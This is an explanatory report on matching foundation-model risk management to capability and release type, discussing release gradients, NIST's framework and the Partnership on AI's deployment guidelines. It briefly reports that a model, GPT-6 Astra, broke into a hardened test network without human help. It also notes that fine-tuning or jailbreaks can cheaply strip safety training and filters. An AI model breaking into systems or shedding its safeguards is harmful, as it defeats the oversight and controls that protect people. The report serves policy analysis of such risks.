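# Tailoring AI risk management guidance to a foundation model's capability and release type

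## Foundation models, release types and the limits of a single framework

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Chatbots, image generators and coding agents run on foundation models, which laws often call "general-purpose AI models". The organisation that trains the model, known as the model provider, also decides how to release it: as a download, through an online service, as a limited release for researchers, or not at all. Tailored risk management guidance matches a provider's precautions to the model's capabilities and release type. The best-known official framework in the United States instead sets out a single set of practices meant for any AI system.

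### Models, systems and applications

A foundation model's central component is its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A provider can publish or withhold the weights and the components around them. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, lists the code that specifies the model's structure, the code for training and running it, and the algorithms that adjust the weights. Training data is another component, and providers that publish weights often withhold it.

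Anyone who has a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run the model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to read clinical notes, but fine-tuning can also undo safety training. Brammer cites researchers who removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

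An application programming interface, or API, lets customers use a model without having a copy of it. The customer's software sends a request, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer comes back.

Most people use a model only as part of a system, which is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, input and output filters, logs, and perhaps tools for browsing or running code. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the same distinction for agents, which are systems that act on their own towards a goal. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* describes an agent system as typically consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with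 tools. An application is a system used for a specific job, such as a bank's tool for checking the faces of new customers.

These distinctions matter because many familiar safeguards, such as filters, are part of the system around the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

### Release as a scale

Public debate tends to sort models into open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with six levels, based on generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

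1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer has access, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access in steps.
3. Hosted: users type into a web page or app that the developer runs, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API: outside software can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, on the developer's servers.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
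6. Fully open: everything is available, as with EleutherAI's language model GPT-J.

Staged release is a slightly odd fit for this list because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe a state. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, researching possible harms between steps, and ended with a downloadable model. Stability AI tried a shorter staged release with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It hosted the model first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

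Gating means choosing who gets access to a model. A developer can combine it with hosted, API or downloadable access, but it works much better with the first two. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and Brammer reports that the weights were on the open internet a week after Meta began taking requests. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but not a reliable technical one.

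Brammer built on this gradient and arrived at seven levels, numbered from 0 to 6. The IST version drops staged release, adds the publication of a technical paper as a level of its own, and splits both API access and downloads in two. It also attaches a risk rating to every level for each of six kinds of risk. Three of the six show the range:

| IST level | What outsiders get | Malicious use | Compliance failure | Reinforcing bias |
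|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Low | Low | Low |
| 2. Query API | Outputs only | Low-medium | Low | High |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs and some insight into components or training | Medium | Low | Medium-high |
| 4. Gated download | Model files, after registration or approval | Medium-high | Medium | Medium |
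| 5. Non-gated download | Model files, for anyone | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| 6. Fully open | All components | High | High | Medium |

"Compliance failure" here means that safeguards, terms of use and legal limits no longer constrain the people who use the model. The ratings are a working group's judgements from 2023, informed by interviews and a survey, not measurements. For one of the remaining risks, models acting without human oversight, Brammer says there were no studies to draw on. The matrix also leaves out benefits by design. The exact colour of a cell therefore deserves little weight.

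The table's overall pattern is more believable than its individual ratings. The risks of misuse and non-compliance rise as control passes from provider to user, for reasons that anyone can check. The risk of bias is highest with a query API, where a model that outsiders cannot inspect may reach millions of people, and falls somewhat once researchers can look inside. Moving a model from an API to a download therefore lowers some risks and raises others, which a single scale from "safe" to "open" would hide.

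The word "open" can also be misleading. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence put extra conditions on very large companies and barred using Llama 2 to train other models. "Open-weight release" means only that the provider has published the weights, which is the fact that matters most for control.

### Who can use a released model

Published model weights are useless to someone who cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (what a user can get out of the released parts, which depends on factors such as languages and documentation).

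By their figures, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors if the user stores its weights at reduced, 8-bit precision. At the original 16-bit precision it needs eleven, or twelve to handle the longest inputs. In early 2025 each processor cost about $25,000, so eight cost about $200,000 and twelve about $300,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model, needs eight larger processors, which cost roughly $256,000 in total. Few universities, and even fewer individuals, buy that much hardware for one project.

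The cost barrier is real for the largest models on the day of release, but it then erodes, so it should not be counted as a safeguard. Users can rent processors by the hour. Other companies host open-weight models and sell access through their own APIs, where Llama 3.1 405B is priced in the same comparison at $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output. Developers also produce distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. A distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion weights could already run on a personal computer.

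Making a model easier to use also has both benefits and risks. A good interface lets a doctor or teacher use a model without writing code, but it also lets people without technical skills misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps built on image models for making fake intimate pictures, which minors have used against other minors. Thin documentation makes a model harder to use, but it mostly hinders people with legitimate aims, such as researchers who want to study a model's flaws and cannot tell what went into it. Interfaces can also mislead researchers, because a hidden content filter may make the underlying model look safer than it is.

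A provider cannot determine from the release type alone who will be able to run its model in the first month, at what cost and through whose service, or how that will look in a year. Two open-weight releases can differ more on these points than an open-weight release and an API do.

### Which controls survive

Release type does determine what the provider can still do after launch. The table compares five common controls across four kinds of release. Closed development here means that only staff and a few outside testers use the model. A research release is a limited release meant to share knowledge. The provider can either host the model or send its weights to approved applicants, so the research release column often holds two answers.

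| Control | Open-weight release | Restricted API | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User verification | Lost. A sign-up form covers only the first download | Survives | Survives | Survives at application; lost if a copy leaks |
| Input and output filters | Lost. The user can switch them off | Survives | Survives | Survives if hosted; lost with downloads |
| Usage monitoring | Lost for local copies. Hosting companies can watch their own traffic | Survives | Survives, if the provider logs its own staff | Survives if hosted; otherwise rests on users' reports |
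| Patching | Weak. The provider can publish a new version, but old copies keep running | Survives, for all users at once | Survives | Survives if hosted; weak with downloads |
| Withdrawal | Lost in practice. The provider can take down its page, not the copies | Survives, for one user or for all | Survives | Survives if hosted; otherwise a request |

"Survives" means that the provider still holds the control, not that the control works. Users of an API share passwords and take screenshots. They also jailbreak models by phrasing requests to get around the safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues note that where a provider sells fine-tuning through its API, customers can override safety training without holding the weights, sometimes by accident. Filters reflect someone's choices about what to block, and the one that shipped with Stable Diffusion mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and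 gore through. Monitoring costs money in proportion to traffic and raises privacy concerns for customers who send sensitive data.

Some other controls also depend on how a model is released. Rate limiting caps how much one user can generate, typically by giving each account an allowance that refills on a schedule, and it works only if the provider runs the server. Licences formally still apply after the weights are downloaded. The Responsible AI Licence, adopted by the makers of the language model BLOOM and of Stable Diffusion, restricts how people may use the model. Solaiman points out that the owner of a downloadable model cannot see most breaches and must pay to pursue the ones it does see.

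An open-weight provider has to manage risk before publication, through the data it removes, the tests it runs, the safety training it builds into the weights (which others may undo), the documentation it writes, and the decision whether to publish. A provider that offers its model through an API can also act on what it learns in the first month of use. This is the most important difference for a generic framework to accommodate.

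### The NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, is the generic framework that others most often build on. It is voluntary, and NIST designed it to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its definition of an AI system covers any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, so it includes both a loan-scoring formula and a frontier chatbot.

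The working part consists of four functions, each with categories and subcategories beneath it. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary on a software-quality site, gives their purposes briefly:

- Govern: set up the culture, policies and accountability for managing AI risk, including risk from suppliers.
- Map: identify the system, its intended use, the people it affects and the risks that follow.
- Measure: choose methods and metrics, and test for those risks.
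- Manage: rank the risks, respond to them, and recover when something goes wrong.

A company that plans to sell a model through an API might, under the govern function, name the person who can stop a launch. Under map, it would list expected customers and likely abuses, and should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Under measure, it would test how readily the model helps with those abuses. Under manage, it would decide which results call for a fix and what happens when a customer finds a problem that the tests missed. Govern applies throughout, while an organisation applies the other functions to particular systems at particular stages and returns to them as things change. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions are not a checklist, nor are they necessarily an ordered set of steps.

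NIST adapts this core through profiles, which apply it to one sector, technology or use. The most important one for foundation models is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a cross-sectoral companion to the framework for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. ClearPoint Strategy, a software vendor, counts 12 categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for the profile, which remains in place even though President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

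The framework is about to change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". Version 1.0 remains the latest final edition until NIST finishes the new one. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence". The term does not imply any particular level of ability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, applies it to credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service in a guide for examiners (OCC, 2026).

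### A generic core or tailored guidance

A single framework for every AI system is hard to apply to foundation models because nobody knows all their uses in advance, their capabilities vary enormously, the available controls depend on how the model is released, and several firms share the work. Defenders of the generic approach can accept most of this and still propose keeping one core framework and adding profiles for the sectors or technologies that need them. Slides from NIST show profiles at several scales, from one bank's use of facial recognition to criminal justice, lending and large language models.

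A single framework has considerable advantages. A company that builds a chatbot, buys a fraud detector and fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model can manage all three through one process with one vocabulary. A generic core also stays current longer than more specific guidance. The graphic that accompanies the 2026 draft still names the four functions of 2023. By contrast, Brammer wrote in December 2023 that average consumer hardware was unlikely to support large, powerful downloadable models. The same report anticipated distillation, but its point about hardware was much weaker by early 2025. A model's release type can change too. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and opened an API seven months later. Under tailored guidance, somebody has to reclassify the model each time this happens, and a provider that dislikes the new category will dispute it.

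How well core-plus-profiles copes depends on which difficulty one has in mind.

**Unknown uses.** Mapping begins with a context of use. That suits a bank, and the OCC framework starts from a "defined purpose and permitted use". The provider of a general model can list likely uses but will miss some. Developers also miss abilities, which Brammer calls capability overhang, and the IST working group believed that outsiders discover most of these abilities after release. The defenders answer that providers can map again as new uses appear. This works well when customers reach the model through an API, because the provider can see in its logs what they are doing and act on what it learns. It works poorly once the model has been downloaded, since the provider can then update the map but do little else. The Generative AI Profile also helps because it starts from the risks of the technology, so a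 provider can work through them before it knows the use.

**Uneven capability.** A profile for generative AI covers systems of every capability level, from a music generator to an agent that can break into a company's network. Even closely related models can differ. Solaiman cites research in which GPT-3 showed significantly higher potential for producing extremist text than GPT-2, its immediate predecessor. In principle, guidance for more capable models can be added to a generic framework. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. But someone must still decide which models count as highly capable, and the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provide no scale for that.

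The reply looks weakest for controls that depend on release. Managing risk includes responding and recovering after a problem appears, and an API provider can do both in an afternoon by changing a filter or closing an account. An open-weight provider can do almost nothing after publication. The advice is still correct for that provider, but nearly all the effort has to move to the weeks before publication, and readers can't learn this from a core whose actions come in no fixed order. A profile could explain it, but NIST's own profiles and drafts divide the field in other ways. One covers a technology, generative AI. Another, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced as a concept in April 2026, covers a sector, critical infrastructure. A draft on AI and cybersecurity, which the consultancy KPMG describes as a companion to the main framework, is organised by type of threat.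 Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a profile for general-purpose models, which partly fills the gap.

Responsibility for a foundation model can be spread over several firms. One company trains a model and publishes the weights, another fine-tunes them, a third hosts the result, and a fourth builds it into a product for schools. Each can carry out all four functions on its own piece of the work. Harm can still arise between them, for instance when the product company assumes that the host filters outputs and the host assumes that the product company does. A core addressed to every "AI actor" gives each of them something to do without settling who does what. NIST has acknowledged the problem, at least for incidents. After a meeting in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying responsibilities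 across developers, deployers and users among the work still to be done. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, had by then tried a different approach, with guidance that a provider selects by capability and release type from the start.

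## The Partnership on AI's guidance by capability and release type

To use the Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a provider selects its model's capability tier and release type on a website, which then shows the guidelines for that combination. The site lists five guidelines for a company that keeps a music generator in the laboratory and 22 for one that sells access to a frontier model.

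The Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI took up the subject in 2022, and formal work began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. More than 40 institutions took part. The Partnership names 15 working-group members, of whom eight worked for technology companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research or policy institutes, and two for the Partnership itself. Several of the companies that would have to follow the guidance thus helped to write it. They knew how models are built and released, but their role is also a reason to scrutinize where the guidance requires little. The Partnership warns readers not to take the text as the view of any contributor or employer.

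Partnership on AI (2023) published the first version of its guidance in London on 24 October 2023, about a week before the UK's AI safety summit, and invited comments until 15 January 2024. It is voluntary and complements regulation. The guidance covers foundation models and the provider's own interfaces to them, such as a chatbot. Developers who build other applications on a model still have to assess the risks of their own use.

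### Choosing a tier and a release type

The provider first chooses one of three capability tiers. Each tier has a short description and a set of questions, and answering "yes" to any of them suggests that tier.

| Tier | Signs that a model belongs here | Examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised narrow purpose | It has a narrow, well-defined task; its abilities carry over poorly to other settings; the risk of misuse is lower | Music generators |
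| Advanced narrow and general purpose | People struggle to tell its output from reality; it could help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks; it is useful in many settings; it handles several kinds of media | Text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generators, code generators, scientific models, chatbots |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Its abilities go significantly beyond the state of the art; its size or computing power greatly exceeds current standards; it shows self-learning beyond current AI; the provider's interfaces let it execute commands or act directly in the real world | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

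Because one sign is enough to place a model in a tier, many models fit two, and the rule is to choose the higher one. A model that designs proteins fits the specialised tier because its task is narrow, but if it could also help someone design a toxin, it belongs in the advanced tier. The rule prevents providers from treating a dangerous model lightly just because its task is narrow.

In its examples, the Partnership put GPT-4, then one of the most capable models on the market, in the advanced tier along with Claude, Bard and Llama. It named no existing model as frontier, so that tier was in effect reserved for future models. The main test for the frontier tier is relative to the state of the art, so a model can stop qualifying as frontier once its competitors catch up, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

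The guidance also varies by release type. An open-weight release, which the Partnership calls "open access", includes at least the weights. Code and training data are optional, and the licence may be commercial. Under restricted API and hosted access, people don't possess the model and can use it only through an interface or platform that limits what they do. In closed development, only the provider's staff and a few outside testers have access.

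A research release is meant to share knowledge. A release qualifies if it presents research artefacts, such as a demo or a fine-tuned version of an existing model, if commercial use would require significant further work, or if the model is less capable and robust than commercial equivalents. The category excludes small individual projects.

These categories are coarser than Solaiman's six levels. A web chat and an API count as the same release type, as do a download of the weights alone and a project that publishes everything. The Partnership handles staged release more neatly, by treating it as a schedule. A provider selects the stage it has reached and returns to the site before the next one.

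The guidance has no rule for choosing a release type when more than one could apply. For example, if a university group publishes a paper with the weights of a strong image generator, the release is open access because it includes weights, but it is also a research release because it presents research artefacts. In the advanced tier, open access releases have 19 guidelines and research releases have ten. The Partnership says only that the research category is for artefacts of restricted utility, while the other categories cover full production models. A cautious provider would apply the guidance's rule for uncertain tiers and follow the longer list.

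Finally, the provider says whether the release is a significant update to an existing model. An update counts if it drastically enhances the model's architecture, knowledge or abilities, poses new risks, or meaningfully widens the range of uses. The Partnership's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. Answering "yes" doesn't change the list of guidelines, but the Partnership recommends going back over those for the chosen combination "as appropriate", which leaves the provider to decide how much of the work to repeat.

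### The 22 guidelines and how they scale

Each guideline has a one-sentence aim and a list of practices. Baseline practices are the suggested minimum for meeting the guidance. Recommended practices go further, "where applicable". The guidelines fall into four groups:

- Research and development (five): scanning for new risks, developing in small steps, securing the model against leaks, disclosing test and safety plans in a "pre-systems card" before development begins, and setting up risk management structures.
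- Before deployment (six): internal evaluations, external evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), a public report on the model's impacts and "key ingredients", documentation for developers, and safeguards against unsafe use.
- After deployment (four): monitoring, incident reporting, decommissioning policies, and common standards for transparency reports.
- Societal impact (seven): support for third-party inspection, responsible sourcing of labour, human rights due diligence, feedback channels, environmental impact, disclosure of synthetic content, and disclosure of severe labour-market risks.

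Only a frontier model behind a restricted API gets all 22. Counting the headings in each list gives these totals:

| Tier | Closed development | Research release | Restricted API | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | 0 |

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), the Partnership on AI's summary document, describes the guidelines as more extensive for more capable models and for "more available release types". The number of guidelines fits this description only up to the restricted API. For an open-weight release, the specialised tier has one fewer guideline than for a restricted API, the advanced tier has the same number, and the frontier tier has none. Releasing the weights mostly changes what the guidelines contain, because the provider loses some controls and has to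 use others.

Tiers with the same number of headings can also differ in how strong their guidance is. For closed development, the specialised and advanced tiers have the same five headings, but scanning for new risks and securing the model are only recommended for specialised models, while they are baseline practices for advanced ones. Security work for advanced models includes penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and checks for poisoned training data.

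In several places, the guidance becomes weaker as a model becomes more capable or more widely available. Transparency that would let outsiders inspect a model and its training data is a baseline practice for a music generator behind an API, only a recommendation for a chatbot behind an API, and a baseline practice again for a frontier model. Scanning for new risks is a baseline practice while an advanced model stays closed, but only a recommendation when the provider makes a research release, although more people can then use the model. Red-teaming is a guideline for a closed frontier model but not for a frontier research release. The Partnership gives no reason for these inconsistencies, which look more like editing mistakes than decisions. A provider that finds one in the guidelines for its own model should follow the stricter guidance from the adjacent category.

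### One guideline across the combinations

The guideline on safeguards against unsafe use shows how tailoring works at the level of individual practices. The table summarises its main practices.

| Tier | Closed development | Research release | Restricted API | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | No guideline | Recommended: a research licence that bans harmful uses; documentation if necessary | Baseline: built-in safety features, terms of use, limited access, rate limits, content filters. Recommended: regular re-testing of controls | Baseline: built-in safety features that are hard to remove, if applicable. Recommended: a responsible AI licence |
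| Advanced | No guideline | Recommended: research licence, documentation, transparency about safeguards | Baseline: built-in safety features, terms of use, identity or eligibility checks, rate limits, content filters, regular re-testing | Baseline: a responsible AI licence and built-in safety features that are hard to remove. Recommended: reviews of downstream use |
| Frontier | No guideline | Baseline: research licence, documentation, transparency about safeguards | Baseline: the same as for an advanced model. Recommended: extra steps so that users read and understand the terms | No practices |

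A model's capability mostly affects how strongly the Partnership recommends a practice. For models offered through an API, re-testing the controls against jailbreaks is optional if the model is specialised and a baseline practice if it is advanced. For models released under a research licence, the same change from optional to baseline comes one capability tier higher.

Release type changes which practices apply. An open-weight provider cannot check its users or filter what they generate, so the minimum expected of it is a legal document and whatever safety features it can build into the model.

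For models released through a restricted API, moving from the advanced to the frontier tier adds no new minimum safeguard against misuse. The added practices are developing the model in small steps, writing the pre-systems card and assessing labour-market risks. These are useful, and the first two may reveal that a model needs stronger guardrails, but the list does not specify which ones.

It is unclear whether providers of open-weight models can meet the Partnership's baseline, which asks for safety features that users cannot easily remove or bypass. The Llama 2 case that Brammer cites shows how cheaply fine-tuning can undo safety training. In November 2024 the Partnership acknowledged, in a *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* checklist for open-weight models, that research on hard-to-remove safety mechanisms was still at an early stage. For a provider working with 2023 methods,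 this baseline practice was closer to a research goal than to a requirement it could meet.

### A voice-cloning model in four releases

A model that copies a person's voice from a short recording and reads out any text in that voice belongs in the advanced tier rather than the specialised tier, even though it performs one narrow task. Listeners may mistake the output for a real person, and a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. Either reason is enough for the advanced tier, and the Partnership explicitly lists voice impersonation there.

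**Closed development.** While the model stays inside the company, five guidelines apply. The company scans for new risks, including what might happen if someone builds the model into an unexpected product. It tests its security. It sets up a review process that can decide against release, and has people from ethics, security and social science evaluate the model. It pays data workers, such as those who label the recordings, above their local living wage. Red-teaming is listed only as one possible way to scan for risks. The list doesn't include keeping a written record of the evaluations, so the company may lack evidence when it has to defend a later decision to release.

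For a **research release**, the company publishes a paper with sample clips and sends the model to approved laboratories. This adds five guidelines, for a total of ten. The new ones cover public reporting, safeguards, monitoring, environmental impact and disclosure of synthetic content. The company has to label the synthetic clips it distributes, with both a notice to the listener and a mark embedded in the file. It also has to keep records of its evaluations and test whether someone could undo the model's safety features by training it further. A licence that bans harmful uses is recommended but not required, which is weak protection for a tool so well suited to fraud.

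**Restricted API.** When the company sells access through an API, the list nearly doubles, to 19. It gains:

- external evaluations
- red-teaming, including by outside experts and affected users
- documentation for developers
- incident reporting
- decommissioning policies, with criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model
- work on standards for transparency reports
- support for third-party inspection, as a recommendation
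- human rights due diligence
- feedback channels

Some practices under existing headings also change. Terms of use replace the research licence. The company verifies its customers' identity or eligibility, limits how much they can generate, and filters content. It now has to give customers a way to label their clips as well as labelling its own.

This list leaves out the test of whether further training would undo the safety features, although the Partnership recommends it for a specialised model behind an API. Customers who fine-tune a model through an API can override its safety training too, so the company should keep the test if it offers fine-tuning on new voices.

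**Open-weight release.** The same 19 headings apply if the company publishes the weights, but several cover different practices. In the safeguards guideline, a responsible AI licence and hard-to-remove safety features replace identity checks, rate limits, content filters and re-testing against jailbreaks. The test against further training is again a baseline practice, as in the research release. Monitoring means following user feedback, for example in forums and on code-sharing sites such as GitHub. Decommissioning means that the company stops hosting the model or changes its licence. The Partnership adds that developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build with the weights.

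The practice on labelling synthetic speech has the same wording for both kinds of release, but it will work less well for downloadable models. When the model is behind an API, the company can mark every clip before it leaves the server, but someone running a downloaded copy may be able to skip that step.

None of the four lists mentions the consent of the person whose voice the model copies, although asking for proof of consent is an obvious safeguard for this product. The Partnership refers providers to a separate set of practices for more on synthetic media. The advanced tier applies the same guidelines to a voice cloner, a general chatbot and a biology model, so each provider still has to work out what "unsafe use" means for its own model.

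Later changes can put the model in a different category again. If the company adds a matching video of the speaker's face, the update rule applies and the company should review its list of guidelines. If it gives the model an interface for placing phone calls, the model starts to act in the real world, which is one of the criteria for a frontier model. The number of guidelines would then rise from 19 to 22 if the model is behind the API, but drop from 19 to none if its weights are published.

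### Open-weight frontier models

A provider that selects "frontier" and "open access" sees two short paragraphs and no guidelines. The Partnership recommends that such providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" to build confidence in their risk management. Open release may become viable over time if adequate safeguards exist. The text does not define "adequate" or specify who decides.

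Leaving the list empty is defensible because nobody can recall published weights, nobody had tested safeguards on models of this kind in 2023, and a list of practices could have looked like permission to publish. But it leaves providers without guidance where mistakes are hardest to undo. A provider that publishes a frontier model anyway, or that has completed the restricted stage and now wants to release the weights, gets less help than one publishing a music generator. The sensible substitute, which the Partnership does not suggest, is to follow the full frontier list during the restricted stage and then the advanced list for open-weight models before publishing the weights.

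The relative definition of "frontier" adds a loophole. A provider can hold its model back until competitors overtake it. The model then counts as merely advanced, and the 19 ordinary guidelines apply, even if no safeguard has improved.

The agent criterion causes more trouble today. In 2023 few products let a model execute commands or act outside the chat window, so the ability helped distinguish frontier models. It is now common, and coding assistants that run programs and browser agents that fill in forms both meet the criterion. If the criterion is read literally and combined with the rule to choose the higher tier, it puts a modest open-weight model with an agent tool in the same empty category as the most powerful systems.

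The criterion also depends on what the provider's "released interfaces or applications" allow. If a provider publishes weights together with an agent tool, the model counts as frontier and no guidelines apply, but if it publishes the same weights without the tool, the model can count as advanced, in which case 19 guidelines apply. Anyone who downloads the weights can add the scaffolding software, so the two releases differ little in what people can eventually do with them.

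In 2024 the Partnership kept the criterion and named it "agentic AI", but the newer checklists changed the threshold from "any" of the signs to "at least some". A provider could take this to mean that acting in the world is not enough without another sign. That reading would keep the tier from including nearly every agent, but the wording is ambiguous. Until the Partnership clarifies it, a provider of an ordinary agent should record which reading it used and add the practices on acting safely that neither tier contains.

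### Closed frontier models

The list for closed frontier models has eight headings: scanning for new risks, developing in small steps, security, risk management structures, internal evaluations, red-teaming, labour sourcing and environmental impact. It includes nothing from the post-deployment group, so the provider has no guideline on monitoring the model in use or reporting incidents. It also omits external evaluations, which the list for frontier research releases includes along with monitoring and a decommissioning policy.

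The omission follows from treating a model as deployed only when outsiders get it, which assumes there are no users to monitor before then. But staff can use a closed model for real work, with access to the company's code and systems, and developers have since disclosed incidents that began during internal use. A frontier model's abilities may also be least understood before release.

A printing error further weakens the original list by putting the text for the pre-systems card under the heading on security vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the list has no security practices, although theft of the weights is one of the main dangers for a model that outsiders are not supposed to have. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for closed frontier models restores the security practices, including penetration testing as a baseline and rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities as a recommendation.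 It also changes red-teaming by independent experts from a recommendation to a baseline practice. The checklist omits the pre-systems card, so the total stays at eight, and it still lacks monitoring and incident reporting.

The 2024 material is also inconsistent about what "closed" means. In the original guidance, only staff and a few outside testers can use a closed model. The newer checklist has "Closed Development" on its cover, but inside it gives the definition of restricted API access. An accompanying blog post, Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), describes closed deployments as models "directly integrated into products without public release" and compares them with recommender systems, which pick what people see on social media.

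A frontier model inside a popular app could reach millions of people. Its provider would choose hosted access under the original definitions and see all 22 guidelines, but under the 2024 description it could choose "closed" and see only eight, none of them on monitoring. It is safer to apply the original test, under which a model isn't closed if the public can use it through a product.

### The 2024 checklists and the promised updates

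The closed checklist was one of three that the Partnership announced on 26 November 2024. It aimed its blog post at the European officials then overseeing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the post, the Partnership argued that guidance should be open to revision, differ by model and release type, and cover other companies as well as the model provider. It chose three combinations of model and release type that it thought called for distinct approaches.

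The Partnership on AI's checklist for frontier models behind a restricted API reproduces all 22 guidelines almost unchanged, but its checklist for advanced open-weight models replaces the 19 guidelines with 15 measures under the headings "prevent", "detect" and "respond". It assigns each measure to named kinds of company, drawing on the Partnership's work earlier that year on the supply chain for open models. New measures include filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages, with an API first and the weights later. The checklist no longer has separate measures for human rights due diligence, environmental impact, labour sourcing or security testing of the provider's own systems.

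The website still shows the 19 guidelines, so a provider of an open-weight chatbot now has two lists from the same organisation. The lists are reasonably compatible, but the Partnership does not say which takes precedence. The checklist is clearer about what fails after release and who should act, while the older list covers more kinds of harm.

The Partnership has not published a full revision since. At the launch, it expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024 and promised to keep the model and release categories current. The new material arrived in July and November 2024, but the three tiers and four release types on the website are still those of 2023 and still mention Bard, a chatbot that Google has since renamed. Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the project lists nothing after the November 2024 blog post, and its *Resource Library* shows no revision among the publications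 from September 2025 to October 2026.

The Partnership had also promised to show every year how the guidance works when providers apply it, with either case examples or an analysis based on public reports. Neither catalogue has the case examples. The library's case studies from 2026 are instead about how employers consult their staff and how unions have negotiated protections from AI.

Two progress reports come closer to fulfilling the other half of the promise. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), Pratt and Tanjaya examined how providers share information about usage, effects on society, incidents and user feedback once their models are in use. They built mainly on the guidelines for transparency reporting and societal impact, and called the work a series of first steps towards adoption. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026)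 examined the same four practices at 13 organisations, using more than 150 public documents. Both reports follow up on the guidance, but they cover what providers disclose after deployment. A case example would have shown how a provider chose its tier, argued over the borderline criteria, and found out which of the listed practices it could carry out.

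## Rating a model's capability

The Partnership on AI uses written descriptions to place a model in a capability tier. Lawmakers, researchers and the largest developers measure the computing power used in training, compare the model with existing ones, or test it for specific dangerous abilities. Most providers will need more than one method, since they can estimate computing power before training starts but need a working model to run a test.

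| Method | What the rater does | Cost | Main users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Matches the model to a list of signs | One meeting | Authors of voluntary guidance | Loose wording puts very different models in one tier |
| Training compute | Multiplies the model's size by the amount of training data | Minutes, for anyone who has both figures | Lawmakers | Developers learn to get the same ability from less compute |
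| Comparison with existing models | Runs standard benchmarks and ranks the results | Computer time for the benchmarks | Researchers and developers | The baseline moves, and an average hides unusual strengths |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Gives the model a harmful task in a controlled setting | Months of preparation for the hardest tests | Frontier developers and government institutes | A weak test makes a capable model look harmless |

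### Written descriptions

Written descriptions work well for rating simple models. The Partnership on AI reserves its specialised tier for models with tight limits on their inputs, subject, output complexity and ability to generalise. The developers of a music generator can quickly decide whether it fits that description.

Descriptions are much worse at separating capable models from each other. One sign of the frontier tier, executing commands, fits both a modest coding assistant and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that broke into a hardened test network without human help. The provider also has to judge abilities that nobody has measured yet, and it has an incentive to get the shorter list of guidelines.

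A description is still a sensible first step because a provider can use it to decide which tests to run. For example, a hacking test is necessary for a coding model but not for a music generator.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The usual estimate is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

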